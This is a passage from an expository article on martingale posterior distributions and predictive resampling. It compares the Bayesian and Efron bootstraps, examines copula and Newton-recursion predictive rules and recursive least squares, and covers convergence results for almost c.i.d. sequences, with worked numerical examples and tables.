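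The first simulated measurement is drawn from a bell curve with mean 1.84 and variance 1 + 1/11, which combines the noise with the uncertainty about θ. The posterior mean then moves one twelfth of the way towards the new value. If that value is 3.00, the mean rises to 1.94. The next measurement moves it one thirteenth of the way, and so on. Over 1,000 simulated measurements, each run's posterior mean fluctuates at first and then settles near a value that differs from run to run. The distribution of these final values is very close to the exact posterior.

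The variance of the final levels can be worked out by hand. The first revision has variance (12/11)/12², which equals 1/11 − 1/12. The second has variance 1/12 − 1/13, and the pattern continues. Revisions of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and nearly everything cancels:

(1/11 − 1/12) + (1/12 − 1/13) + … + (1/1010 − 1/1011) = 1/11 − 1/1011.

This is 98.9% of the posterior variance, and an infinite run would give all of it. Doob's theorem guarantees the match here because the rule comes from a prior and a likelihood. The example shows where a posterior's spread comes from, but it doesn't test the method on rules without a prior.

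### Resampling with and without updating

Perhaps the simplest rule for predicting the next observation from an unknown distribution is to assign probability 1/n to each of the n observations already seen. Predictive resampling with this rule is equivalent to the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which Donald Rubin introduced in a different form in 1981.

The rule works like a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for each real observation. Each simulated value copies an earlier one and makes further copies of it more likely. In the long run, the shares of the n original values settle on random weights that add up to 1, and all such sets of weights are equally likely. A statistician can therefore skip the simulation and draw the weights directly, as Rubin did.

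Bradley Efron's bootstrap, from 1979, is older and better known than the Bayesian bootstrap. It draws n values from the original list, returning each one after the draw but never adding a copy. It then computes the quantity of interest from the new list and repeats the process. Fong and colleagues compare the two procedures and trace the difference to whether the list is updated after each draw. Each of Efron's lists represents another dataset that the same experiment might have produced, so the spread of the results describes how much an estimate would vary from one experiment to the next. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps the real dataset and fills in the rest of the population, so its spread describes uncertainty about the population.

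This explains why Efron's lists must have length n. With a million draws and no updating, every list would have almost the same composition as the original data, and the spread would nearly disappear. The Bayesian bootstrap can continue indefinitely because updating preserves the spread.

In practice the two often agree closely. For seven heads in ten flips, the variance of the share of heads is 0.21/11, or 0.0191, under the Bayesian bootstrap and 0.21/10, or 0.0210, under Efron's. Holmes's example has five children with heights of 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140 cm. The two bootstraps give the following probabilities for the median:

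| Median (cm) | Bayesian bootstrap | Efron's bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 125 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 130 | 0.375 | 0.365 |
| 135 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 140 | 0.063 | 0.058 |

Draper and Guo state a theorem that the two kinds of resampling become indistinguishable as the dataset grows, and report good agreement with as few as 25 observations. They conclude that Efron's bootstrap is a form of Bayesian inference. The table also shows a weakness of both methods. They give a median of 132 cm zero probability because no child in the sample has that height. Fong and colleagues avoid this by using smooth rules that spread probability between the observed values.

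### The cost of stopping early

A computer has to stop each run at a finite N, and the resulting error depends on what it records at the end. Under the urn rule, after seven heads in ten flips, the exact epistemic variance is 0.0171. Suppose each run simulates m more flips, of which K are heads. The computer could record the updated prediction, (8 + K)/(12 + m); the share of heads among the simulated flips alone, K/m; or the share among all the flips, (7 + K)/(10 + m), which is what Fong and colleagues' definition gives when it uses the completed dataset. The table gives the variance of each as a multiple of the exact value.

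| Simulated flips | Updated prediction | Share among all flips | Share among simulated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 13 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.992 | 1.012 |

The variance of the updated prediction is only m/(12 + m) of the epistemic variance, because it leaves out the revisions that later flips would have caused. The share among the simulated flips varies too much, because the share in m flips would not match θ exactly even if θ were known. This adds aleatoric noise with a variance of 0.2051/m. At m = 12 the noise variance equals the epistemic variance, so the total is double the correct figure.

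These two errors suggest a simple check on whether the runs are long enough. For any exchangeable rule, the true variance is at least the variance of the updated prediction and at most the variance of the simulated share. If these two variances are far apart, the runs are too short. Adding more runs of the same length won't help, because it only estimates the same two variances more precisely.

The right length also depends on how much real data there is. After n real flips and m simulated ones, the updated prediction has m/(n + 2 + m) of the full variance. A thousand simulated flips are plenty after ten real ones, but after a thousand real ones they reveal only about half of the remaining uncertainty. Holmes recommends making N large enough that no uncertainty relevant to the analysis remains. Judging from the urn example, this usually means many times n.

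Stopping at N is sometimes exactly right. Suppose a clinical trial will enrol 22 patients, and seven of the first ten have responded. To predict the share of all 22 who will respond, the computer should simulate the remaining twelve patients and stop, which introduces no truncation error. Under the urn rule, the variance of this final share is 0.0102. This is smaller than the variance of the long-run share, 0.0171, because the trial's result already includes ten known outcomes. Statisticians used this kind of simulation for surveys and for interim checks on trials before the martingale posterior was named.

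### The published discussion

Fong, Holmes and Walker presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 2022, and the society's journal printed it with comments, including Dawid's (2024) *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Fong, Holmes and Walker*. Dawid had recommended in 1984 that statisticians specify models as sequences of one-step forecasts. But Fong and colleagues explain that he regarded forecasting as the main task of statistics, whereas they use forecasts to learn about a population. This requires stricter conditions, because a sequence of good forecasts need not have a limit with the right mean.

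Rossell, in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, stresses that the method is not free of priors, though he notes that the paper he discusses never claims it is. Dividing a posterior by the likelihood gives the implied prior. For the Bayesian bootstrap with seven heads in ten flips, the posterior is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)² and the likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so the implied prior is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is a strange prior for a coin, because it is lowest at one half and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. Rossell's own example, with 100 flips of a fair coin, also has an implied prior with little weight near one half. He warns that such priors could cause trouble when a statistician compares models by how well each one, prior included, predicted the data.

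The implied prior generally depends on the data, so the method loses the usual coherence of Bayesian updating. Holmes accepts this as the trade-off for using all the data to find the best predictive rule, and he warns users to take care when they use the same data to choose the rule and to draw conclusions from it.

Rossell also doubts that predictions are always easier to specify than priors. In regression, for example, a prior on the coefficients implies a prior on how much of the variation the model explains, which most people can judge. Fong and colleagues argue for specifying predictions because data can test them but cannot directly test a prior. This argument is good when there are enough data for the test, but weaker for small samples, where the prior matters most.

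Rossell objects that the method has to solve a new optimisation problem in every run, which may take at least as much computation as sampling from an ordinary posterior. At a 2025 post-Bayesian seminar, Fong reported a regression in which predictive resampling took 0.03 seconds, compared with two minutes for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way of sampling from a posterior. But that example used a rule that takes very little computation to update. Rossell's related point, that the computation required limits which rules are practical, still holds.

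His last objection is that some uncertainty remains even with infinite data. His example is a regression that keeps adding terms as observations arrive, so that the unknown coefficients always far outnumber the observations. The posterior for the coefficients then never narrows to a point. A simpler case is a drug that affects each patient differently, where a doctor measures each patient once, with some error. After measuring a million more patients, the doctor would know how the drug's effects vary across the population but still not know its exact effect on the first patient.

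Fong and colleagues discuss a similar set-up and say that the missing data are then the patients' true effects, which a statistician can simulate instead of future measurements. This seems reasonable, but simulating a true effect from a noisy measurement requires a model of how the two are related, and the method was meant to make such models unnecessary. At the seminar, Fong listed as a weakness that this kind of structure is difficult to build in without a likelihood and prior. In its basic form, then, the martingale posterior suits only quantities that unlimited observations would reveal.

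Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo (2024), in *A discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions" by Fong, Holmes and Walker*, point out that many c.i.d. rules give different answers when the same data are put in a different order, even if the original order meant nothing. Fong and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging the starting prediction over about ten random orderings. Catalano and colleagues would prefer rules that treat any fixed number of observations as exchangeable, even if the probabilities for n observations disagree with those for n + 1. Such rules would remove the dependence on order, but the probability of the same ten results could then depend on whether the statistician planned to collect an eleventh, which may be harder to defend than some sensitivity to order.

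### A model of the data or an estimator

In July 2026, Dreassi and colleagues, who distinguish a model of the data from an estimator, found it unclear which of the two this method's predictive rule is meant to be. Their example is the Bayesian bootstrap. If its rule is used from the start, every observation equals the first, yet Fong and colleagues simulate from the rule as though it were a model of the data.

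The algorithm requires the simulation to start after the ten real flips, when the urn holds seven white balls and three black ones. Both colours therefore keep appearing, and the simulated flips are exchangeable. The existence and unbiasedness conditions also concern only what happens after the real data. Holmes defends leaving the real data unmodelled: "Why model what you have, you have it?" The collapse that Dreassi and colleagues describe happens in a part of the sequence that the algorithm never simulates.

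A rule that gives a fair-coin guess a weight of 0.01 avoids the collapse. The urn rule gives that guess a weight of 2, and the bootstrap gives it none. The new rule is exchangeable from the first flip, and after seven heads in ten its epistemic variance is 0.0191, the same as the bootstrap's. *The predictive view of Bayesian inference* (Fong, 2021) describes the Bayesian bootstrap as the limit of such rules as the weight goes to zero. But before any flips, the rule gives seven heads in ten a probability of only about 0.0012, because it makes nearly every flip likely to match the first. The bootstrap's answer therefore closely approximates that of a coherent model, but hardly anyone would have believed that model before seeing the data.

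The collapse also occurs in practice whenever the data lack a possible outcome. After ten heads in ten flips, the Bayesian bootstrap simulates only heads, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. The urn rule gives the next flip an 11/12 chance of heads, with an epistemic variance of 0.0059. With five children's heights, the bootstrap also assigns zero probability to any child in the population being taller than 140 cm.

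The more general complaint is harder to dismiss, because Fong and colleagues do use the rule first as their best estimate of the true distribution and then, once the real data run out, as a model of the future. Nothing in the two conditions ensures that the spread of the simulated futures matches the actual error of the estimate. The two nearly match for the bootstrap, where the spread is 0.0191 and Efron's method gives 0.0210, but they can differ widely for the recency-weighted rule. If a coin has a bias of 0.7 and q is 0.9, the rule's predictions eventually fluctuate around 0.7 with a variance of about 0.011, while the martingale posterior has a variance of about 0.20, on average, however many real flips there have been. Anyone proposing a new rule therefore has to show separately that its spread is about right, by proof or by measuring its *coverage*, which is how often its intervals contain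 the true value over repeated datasets.

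## Predictive rules built to satisfy the property

Nearly every rule that statisticians have designed to be c.i.d. forms the new prediction as a weighted average of the old one and a distribution that depends on the latest observation:

Pₙ₊₁(A) = (1 − wₙ) Pₙ(A) + wₙ K(A | Xₙ₊₁).

Here A is any set of values, wₙ is the weight on the new observation, and K, the *kernel*, usually puts most of its probability near Xₙ₊₁. To check the martingale condition, average both sides over Xₙ₊₁, drawn from Pₙ. The first term stays as it is, so the condition holds if

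E[K(A | Xₙ₊₁) | X₁, …, Xₙ] = Pₙ(A).

The kernel must equal the old prediction on average. The weight, like the number of extra balls in an urn, may depend on earlier observations but not on the new one.

The simplest kernel puts all its probability on the observed value. It passes the check because the new observation falls in A with probability Pₙ(A). The urn, the recency-weighted rule and the Bayesian bootstrap all use it. For measurements such as heights, though, it predicts exact repeats of old values. Replacing each point with a bell curve of fixed width, as a kernel density estimate does, avoids these repeats but breaks the property, because a draw from the old prediction plus fresh noise is more spread out than the old prediction. It is difficult to find a smooth kernel that adds no spread.

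### Newton's recursion

One solution is to take the kernel from Bayes' rule. In a *mixture model*, each observation depends on its own hidden value, and the aim is to learn how the hidden values are distributed. Suppose some students prepared for a test and others did not. A prepared student answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, and an unprepared one with probability 0.3. A teacher sees one answer from each student and wants to know what share prepared.

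Michael Newton and his collaborators proposed a fast method for such problems in the late 1990s, extending a 1978 procedure by Adrian Smith and Udi Makov. The method uses the current estimate of the share as the prior probability that the newest student prepared. It updates that probability with Bayes' rule, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the result.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and the first student has weight 1/2. After a correct answer, the probability that the student prepared is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the estimate rises to 0.625. After a wrong answer, that probability is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, so the estimate falls to 0.3125. A correct answer has probability 0.6, so the expected new estimate is 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.3125 = 0.5, the same as the starting estimate. This happens because whether the newest student prepared is a fixed event, so by the tower property its posterior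 probability equals its prior probability on average.

Fortini and Petrone used this argument to prove that the observations are c.i.d. and that the estimates converge to a random limit. Statisticians had mostly treated the recursion as a quick approximation to a Bayesian model with a *Dirichlet process* prior, a standard prior over unknown distributions. Fortini and Petrone showed that someone who predicts with the recursion is assuming a different model, which becomes an exchangeable mixture in the long run and has its own implied prior. Under fairly mild conditions, that prior produces smooth distributions of hidden values, whereas a Dirichlet process always produces discrete ones.

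The recursion is fast because it never revises its estimates for earlier students. A full Bayesian analysis would revise them, since a wrong answer from the second student makes it a little less likely that the first one prepared. With a weight of 1/3 on the second student, the recursion gives 0.481 when a correct answer is followed by a wrong one and 0.401 when the wrong answer comes first. The matching Dirichlet process model gives 0.423 in either order.

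Each step also requires an integral over the possible hidden values. A computer can evaluate this integral on a grid when each observation has one hidden number, but the grid becomes too large to use when each hidden value has several dimensions.

### Copula updates

Hahn, Martin and Walker avoided the integral in 2018 with a rule that works on the observations directly. It uses a *copula*, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one varies on its own. Fong and colleagues proved that, for a single continuous measurement, a rule keeps its density a martingale if and only if every update has the form

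pₙ₊₁(y) = c(Pₙ(y), Pₙ(yₙ₊₁)) pₙ(y),

where pₙ is the predictive density, Pₙ(y) is the probability of a value up to y, and c is a copula density. The copula describes the dependence between the next two observations, given the past. A statistician can therefore choose a c.i.d. rule by choosing copulas. Every exchangeable Bayesian model has its own sequence of them, though few have usable formulas.

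Hahn, Martin and Walker derived their predictive rule from the first update of a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, where the formula is simple, and used the same form for every later update. Each update mixes the old prediction with a kernel whose width depends on a number ρ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first prediction is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ = 0.8. If the first observation is 1, the kernel is a bell curve with mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The weight on the first observation is 1/2, so the new prediction is an equal mix of the two curves, and the chance that the next observation is positive rises from 0.5 to 0.704. The property holds because the kernels average back to the original curve when the first observation is drawn from the first prediction. The kernel's centre is 0.8 times that observation, so the centre has variance 0.64,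 and adding the kernel's own variance of 0.36 gives 1. An ordinary kernel density estimate would centre the kernel on the observation itself instead of pulling it towards the mean of the first prediction, so the total variance would be 1.36 and the property would fail.

After the first update, the prediction is no longer a bell curve. The rule therefore stretches the measurement axis until the prediction is a bell curve again, builds the kernel on the stretched axis, and converts the result back. The same check then works at every step.

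The stretching also reduces the computation needed for simulation. For a continuous measurement, Pₙ(Yₙ₊₁) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the prediction is, so the computer can draw that number directly without generating the observation.

Fong and colleagues extended the rule to several variables by updating one variable at a time, each conditional on those before it. A version that ignores this conditioning breaks the martingale property and performed badly in their tests. For regression, the rule can model the explanatory variables and the response together, or the response alone. Modelling the response alone is faster and predicts better when there are many explanatory variables, but its uncertainty should grow far from the data and does not always do so. A similar update handles yes-or-no responses, but the shortcut with uniform numbers no longer works for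 them.

### Kernels that ignore earlier data

The kernels in Newton's recursion and the copula rule change shape as the prediction changes. Berti and colleagues showed that a kernel can also depend on the new observation alone. For example, a first prediction might spread children's heights evenly between 100 and 160 cm, with the range divided into cells of 10 cm. The kernel for a height of 127 cm is then an even spread over the cell from 120 to 130 cm. If the kernel has a weight of 1/2, this observation raises that cell's probability from 1/6 to 7/12, while a height outside the cell would lower it to 1/12. The cell's expected probability after the observation is (1/6)(7/12) + (5/6)(1/12) = 1/6, the same as before the observation.

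The cells may become finer as data arrive, but not coarser. An even spread over 120–130 cm is the average of even spreads over 120–125 and 125–130, so halving the cells preserves the martingale property. Merging 10 cm cells into 20 cm cells would break it by letting probability move from 120–130 into 130–140. Refining the cells does make the predictions depend on the order of the data, because an early height stays spread over a wide cell while a later one is spread over a narrower cell. The order would not matter if the cells were fixed and the weights were the urn's.

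Berti and colleagues also give a rule that involves no mixing. Every prediction is a bell curve, and each observation moves its mean and reduces its variance. If the first prediction has mean 0 and variance 1 and the next is to have variance 0.8, the mean must move √0.2, or about 45%, of the way to the observation. The new mean then has variance 0.2, which replaces the variance removed from the prediction. The final variance is explicit in this rule. If it is 0.5, the remaining epistemic variance of the mean is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it is zero, the rule implies that the observations settle on a single value. The same construction works with the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

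### How weights and bandwidth set the spread

For weighted-average rules, the epistemic variance of a probability P(A) is the expected sum, over all future observations, of the squared weight times the variance of K(A | X). The squared weights must have a finite sum, or the predictions may collapse onto single values, as they do under the recency-weighted rule. The sum of the weights, unsquared, must be infinite, or the initial guess will keep some influence forever. Weights close to 1/n meet both requirements, as do weights equal to 1/n raised to any power strictly between one half and one.

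For Newton's recursion with a large dataset, Fortini and Petrone's normal approximation for the share of hidden values in a set has a variance equal to V times the sum of the squared future weights. V measures how informative one more observation would be about its own hidden value. At n = 1,000, the sum is about 0.001 for weights near 1/n, 0.063 for weights near 1/n^(3/4), and 0.3 for weights near 1/n^(2/3). With the same V, intervals are therefore about 17 times as wide for weights near 1/n^(2/3) as for weights near 1/n.

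Fortini and Petrone simulated 1,000 observations from a known distribution of hidden values with two peaks. The recursion with weights 1/(1 + n) or 1/(100 + n) gave narrow 95% intervals that missed the true distribution, while weights that fell more slowly gave wider intervals. The same happened with 5,000 observations and five peaks. A rule that hardly responds to data converges quickly, so it gives narrow intervals even though it has learned little. They point out that this danger is just as real for ordinary exchangeable models, which have no visible weight to reveal it.

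Fong and colleagues found the same problem with the copula rule. The weights that Hahn, Martin and Walker suggested, 1/(i + 1) for the ith observation, estimated densities well but understated the uncertainty. Fong and colleagues replaced them with (2 − 1/i)/(i + 1), which they derived from the Dirichlet process mixture by assuming, for simplicity, that every observation belongs to its own cluster. For large i these weights are nearly twice as big, so the variance is about four times as big.

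The *bandwidth* ρ also affects the spread, although Fong and colleagues describe it as controlling the smoothness of the density and the weights as responsible for the uncertainty. A lower ρ gives a wider kernel, which changes any one probability less and so reduces the spread. For the probability that an observation exceeds the current median, with the new weights and a large dataset, the copula rule's standard deviation is about 0.80 times the Bayesian bootstrap's at ρ = 0.5, 1.27 times at ρ = 0.77, and 1.63 times at ρ = 0.93, even though the rule is exactly c.i.d. in all three cases.

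Fong and colleagues choose the ρ with which the rule best predicts each real observation from the earlier ones. This gave ρ = 0.77 for 50 simulated measurements and 0.93 for the speeds of 82 galaxies. In the simulation, the 95% intervals contained most of the true density and resembled those of a Dirichlet process mixture. However, they had tuned the mixture to match the smoothness of the copula rule's estimate, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence.

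Their proofs do not quite cover the rule they recommend. The proof that the estimated density converges to the true one requires weights of a/(i + 1) with a below 2/5, about a fifth of the recommended size. The proof that a simulated density converges to a final density requires ρ below 0.58 with the recommended weights, but both fitted values of ρ are higher. They conjecture that this limit on ρ is unnecessary.

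### The order of the data

The copula rule's predictions depend on the order of the data, even with only two observations. With ρ = 0.8, the rule gives the next observation a 0.434 chance of being positive if the first two are 1 and then −1, and a 0.566 chance if −1 comes first. If the order is arbitrary, nothing about the data justifies this difference.

The larger, recommended weights make the result depend more on the order of the observations. With weights of 1/(i + 1), every observation has an equal share of the final mixture, and order matters only through the shapes of the kernels. With the recommended weights, an observation's share grows roughly in proportion to its position, so in a dataset of 100, the last observation has a share of about 2% and the tenth about 0.2%.

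Fong and colleagues address this by averaging the starting prediction over random orderings of the data. For the two observations above, the average is 0.5 if it includes both orders. The simulation needs no shuffling, because a c.i.d. sequence is asymptotically exchangeable and the simulated runs are long.

Fortini and Petrone are less satisfied with averaging over orderings. The result depends on how many orderings the statistician tries, and any practical number is a tiny fraction of those possible, since even ten observations have more than three million. Averaging must also start over with each new observation, which removes the main advantage of a recursive rule for data that arrive in a stream. They prefer to reduce the dependence on order by keeping the early weights small. In their simulations, weights of 1/(1 + n) made the estimates visibly sensitive to order. Weights of 1/(100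 + n) nearly removed the sensitivity, but the rule learned too slowly. Their compromise uses the small weights for the first 500 observations and weights that fall more slowly afterwards.

### Updating a parameter

If a statistician assumes a family of distributions, such as bell curves, the rule can predict each observation using the distribution at the current estimate of a parameter θ, then update the estimate. The update is proportional to the *score*, the slope of the log-probability of the observation as θ changes. When the observation comes from the distribution with parameter θ, the score at θ averages zero, so the estimate is a martingale.

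*Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) gives the standard form,

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + s(yᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) / (i · I(θᵢ₋₁)),

where s is the score and I, the Fisher information, is its variance. Suppose ten waits for a bus averaged 4 minutes, and the family is the exponential distribution with mean θ. The score is (y − θ)/θ² and the information is 1/θ², so the update moves the estimate by (y − θ)/i. A simulated wait of 15 minutes would raise it from 4 to 4 + 11/11 = 5. The expected wait is 4, so the expected change is zero. Adding up all future revisions gives a final variance of 1.595, close to the 1.6 that the textbook formula θ²/n gives for the squared standard error.

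The step size comes from Bayes' rule. *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025) expands the likelihood around the posterior mean and shows that the score update is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian update. To first order, a new observation moves the posterior mean by the posterior variance times the score. In a large dataset the posterior variance is about 1/(n · I), which gives the formula above.

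The martingale here is θ. The predictions are usually only approximately a martingale, because averaging over the possible values of the next estimate spreads the prediction out slightly. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* shows that θ still converges to a finite limit if the score has mean zero and finite variance. The simulation can start from any estimate, such as the value of θ that makes the real data most probable. That estimate does not depend on the order of the data, so the resulting uncertainty doesn't either. The drawback is that one method produces the estimate and another its uncertainty, and the theory then depends on which estimate the statistician chose.

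Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026), in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, use one update for both. The rule predicts a response as a weighted sum of explanatory variables, and after each observation it changes the coefficients by

βₙ₊₁ = βₙ + gₙ₊₁ (yₙ₊₁ − xₙ₊₁ · βₙ),

where x contains the explanatory variables and g depends only on them. The bracket is the prediction error, which averages zero under the rule, so the coefficients are a martingale. Engineers and statisticians have used this recursion since 1950 because it reproduces a least-squares fit exactly, with a penalty on large coefficients. The fit is the same in any order.

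The distribution of the errors is a separate choice. Heavy-tailed errors change the spread and shape of the martingale posterior but do not change the estimate, so outliers still affect the estimate as strongly as they do in ordinary least squares.

The error variance affects the spread too. In the earlier example with a bell curve and ten measurements, the posterior variance was 1/11, or 0.0909. The recursion gives the same value if the next prediction has variance 12/11, which includes the uncertainty about the mean. If the prediction's variance stays at 1, the posterior variance is 0.0869. With 50 coefficients and 150 simulated observations, Agnoletto and colleagues found that 95% intervals had about 95% coverage with the larger prediction variance and about 93.5% with the constant variance.

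### Comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Agnoletto and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the response depended on 15 variables through smooth curves and the errors were heavy-tailed. They compared it with a conventional Bayesian version of the same model and with BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees. Both of these need Markov chain Monte Carlo. The figures below are averages over 30 datasets of each size, and the coverage and width are for 95% intervals for the mean response.

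| | Least-squares rule | Bayesian model | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| **450 observations** | | | |
| Coverage | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.975 |
| Interval width | 2.44 | 2.60 | 5.23 |
| Mean squared error | 0.438 | 0.420 | 1.291 |
| Seconds | 0.72 | 27.5 | 177 |
| **1,500 observations** | | | |
| Coverage | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Interval width | 1.33 | 1.30 | 3.34 |
| Mean squared error | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.679 |
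| Seconds | 2.0 | 76.7 | 426 |

The least-squares rule was about 38 times as fast as the conventional model, slightly less accurate, and slightly overconfident in the smaller datasets. BART's task was harder because it does not assume that the variables' effects are additive. On real blood-fat measurements from 119 American men and boys, the rule took 0.11 seconds and had a mean squared error of 0.263 on the 36 people held out for testing, compared with 6.68 seconds and 0.249 for the conventional model.

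The method is fast partly because Agnoletto and colleagues draw one sequence of future explanatory variables and use it in every simulated run, so the computer calculates the gains only once. In the test with 50 coefficients, this cut the time from about 6 seconds to 0.08 seconds and left the coverage almost unchanged. They also stop each simulation at ten times the size of the real dataset. This leaves out about a tenth of the variance, which they restore by adding a normal draw to each run.

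Fong and colleagues reported similar gains for the copula rule. Fitting it to the galaxy speeds and drawing 1,000 samples took 2.5 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a Dirichlet process mixture. For two air-quality measurements on 111 days, it took 11 seconds, compared with four minutes. These comparisons are biased towards the rule, because it ran on a graphics processor and the mixture on a laptop's main processor. The times also leave out 10 to 20 seconds of compilation, which would remove much of the advantage for the galaxies. The copula rule favoured four peaks in the distribution of galaxy speeds, while the mixture favoured five.

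Fong and colleagues found that the copula rule gave better density estimates on held-out data than three alternatives on all four datasets they tried. It did best on four of eight regression and classification datasets, where they compared it with linear models and Gaussian processes. These scores measure the predictions from which simulation starts, so they do not test the spread that simulation adds.

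Both methods also choose their tuning values from the data and then hold them fixed while simulating. As a result, the least-squares study's intervals for the 90th percentile of the response had exactly the same width as those for the mean, although the percentile also depends on how heavy the tails are, which remains uncertain given the data. Agnoletto and colleagues suggest putting a prior on the tuning values, which would bring back part of what the predictive approach was meant to avoid.

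## Rules that satisfy the property only approximately

Given ten measurements, many people would predict the eleventh with a normal distribution that has the sample's mean and variance. This rule takes one line of code and, unlike the copula rule, ignores the order of the data, but it fails the c.i.d. condition. So do ordinary kernel density estimates and most rules that fit a family of distributions and predict from the best-fitting member. It seems odd that the condition admits the copula rule but excludes all of these, so several statisticians have asked how far a rule can depart from the condition and still converge.

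### The plug-in bell curve

Garelli, Leisen and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of predictive distributions driven by sample means and variances*, studied the bell-curve rule. Write Mₙ for the mean of the first n observations and Qₙ for their average squared distance from it. The next observation changes the variance to

Qₙ₊₁ = [n/(n + 1)] Qₙ + [n/(n + 1)²] (Xₙ₊₁ − Mₙ)².

Under the rule's own probabilities, the squared distance on the right has expected value Qₙ, so

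E[Qₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ] = Qₙ (1 − 1/(n + 1)²).

On average, then, the curve gets slightly narrower with every simulated observation. After ten measurements, the next observation multiplies the variance by an average of 1 − 1/121, the one after it by 1 − 1/144, and so on. After n measurements, the product of all the remaining factors is n/(n + 1), so with ten measurements the final variance averages 10/11 of the present one. If each step removed a fraction 1/n instead of about 1/n², the product would be zero and the curve would shrink to a point.

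The next observation shifts the mean by an amount with variance Qₙ/(n + 1)², and the curve's variance falls by exactly that much on average. The next observation and the one after it therefore have the same mean and the same variance. For ten measurements with a variance of 1, uncertainty about the final mean accounts for 1/11 of the total variance and noise accounts for 10/11.

The rule fails the c.i.d. condition because its predictions for the next observation and the one after it have different shapes. The next observation comes from a single bell curve. The one after comes from a mixture of bell curves with slightly different centres and widths, which has heavier tails. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 3 for a bell curve with variance 1, and 3.05 for the twelfth measurement when it is predicted from the first ten.

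Garelli and colleagues proved that the predictions still converge to a bell curve with a random mean and variance, at a rate close to 1/√n. The convergence also holds for many other shapes. They conclude that predictive resampling requires the predictions to converge but not to form a martingale.

### Almost c.i.d. sequences

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a coin flip, it is the difference between their probabilities of heads. After one head, the rounded urn rule gives the next flip a 0.7 chance of heads and the flip after that a 0.71 chance, so the distance between the distributions for the two flips is 0.01.

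Battiston and Cappello call a sequence *almost c.i.d.*, or a.c.i.d., if after every history the distributions of the next two observations are within a stated distance ξ(n) of each other:

|P(Xₙ₊₂ ∈ A | X₁, …, Xₙ) − P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ A | X₁, …, Xₙ)| ≤ ξ(n) for every event A.

The condition reduces to the c.i.d. property when every ξ(n) is zero, and it excludes no rule when every ξ(n) is 1. It is useful when the ξ(n) have a finite sum. For the plug-in bell curve, the distance is about 0.35/(n + 1)² when n is large, so the distances have a finite sum.

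The bounds may depend on the data so far, and they needn't be small. Until the first head, the jump rule gives the next flip a 0.5 chance of heads and the following one a 0.7 chance, so ξ(n) is 0.2. After the first head, ξ(n) is zero. The expected total is 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.4. The jump rule is therefore a.c.i.d. with a finite expected total, although its prediction starts at 0.5 and always ends at 0.9. This is possible because the a.c.i.d. condition restricts predictions only in the distant future.

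### Why a finite total is enough

Pick an event A and write pₙ for its predicted probability after n observations. The definition implies that the expected value of pₙ₊₁ is at most pₙ + ξ(n). Now subtract from each prediction all the slack allowed so far:

pₙ − [ξ(0) + … + ξ(n − 1)].

The expected change in this quantity is never positive. Doob's trader, who buys low and sells high, can't make money on average from a price that stays level or drifts down. If the total slack has a finite expected value, the trader's possible losses are limited too, so the price can't keep swinging between two levels forever and must converge. The running total of ξ(n) also converges, so pₙ does too. Battiston and Cappello take this step from a 1971 theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund, then extend it from single events to the whole distribution.

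The second step is a lemma by Aldous that a sequence is asymptotically exchangeable if its predictions converge. This is because, as with c.i.d. sequences, one more observation late in the sequence hardly changes the prediction, so the next few observations behave like independent draws from the limiting distribution. Agnoletto and colleagues use the lemma for their least-squares rule, where the coefficients are a martingale.

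Leisen and colleagues sharpened the lemma slightly and showed that its converse is false. In one example, observations come in independent pairs, and the second member of each pair depends on increasingly fine detail of the first. The predictions for second members never converge. But the dependence eventually becomes too fine to affect the probability that a pair falls in any given pair of ranges, so the sequence is still asymptotically exchangeable.

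They also propose a condition of their own, that the predictions form a *quasi-martingale*. For every event, the expected sizes of the predictable changes must have a finite sum:

E|E[p₁ | no data] − p₀| + E|E[p₂ | X₁] − p₁| + … < ∞.

This condition is looser than the a.c.i.d. condition with a finite expected total, because it averages over histories and doesn't need one bound for all events at once. It covers some urns that fail the c.i.d. condition. For example, suppose an urn starts with one white and one black ball. A white draw adds either one or three white balls with equal probability, and a black draw adds two black balls. The chance of white is 0.5 on the first draw and 0.492 on the second. A clinical trial that assigns treatments with an urn could behave this way if two treatments worked equally well on average but one had more variable results.

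Every weighted-average rule whose weights have a finite sum also satisfies the quasi-martingale condition, whatever its kernel. This result is of limited use because the initial guess in such a rule always keeps some influence.

Other ways of loosening the c.i.d. property do not guarantee that a sequence comes to resemble an exchangeable one. One lets the next observation have a different distribution and requires only that all later observations share a distribution given the past. Leisen and colleagues give a counterexample using the sequence of differences between consecutive throws of a die. These differences meet the looser requirement, but neighbouring ones always share a throw, so they never come to resemble an exchangeable sequence.

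### Fitted families, kernels and forests

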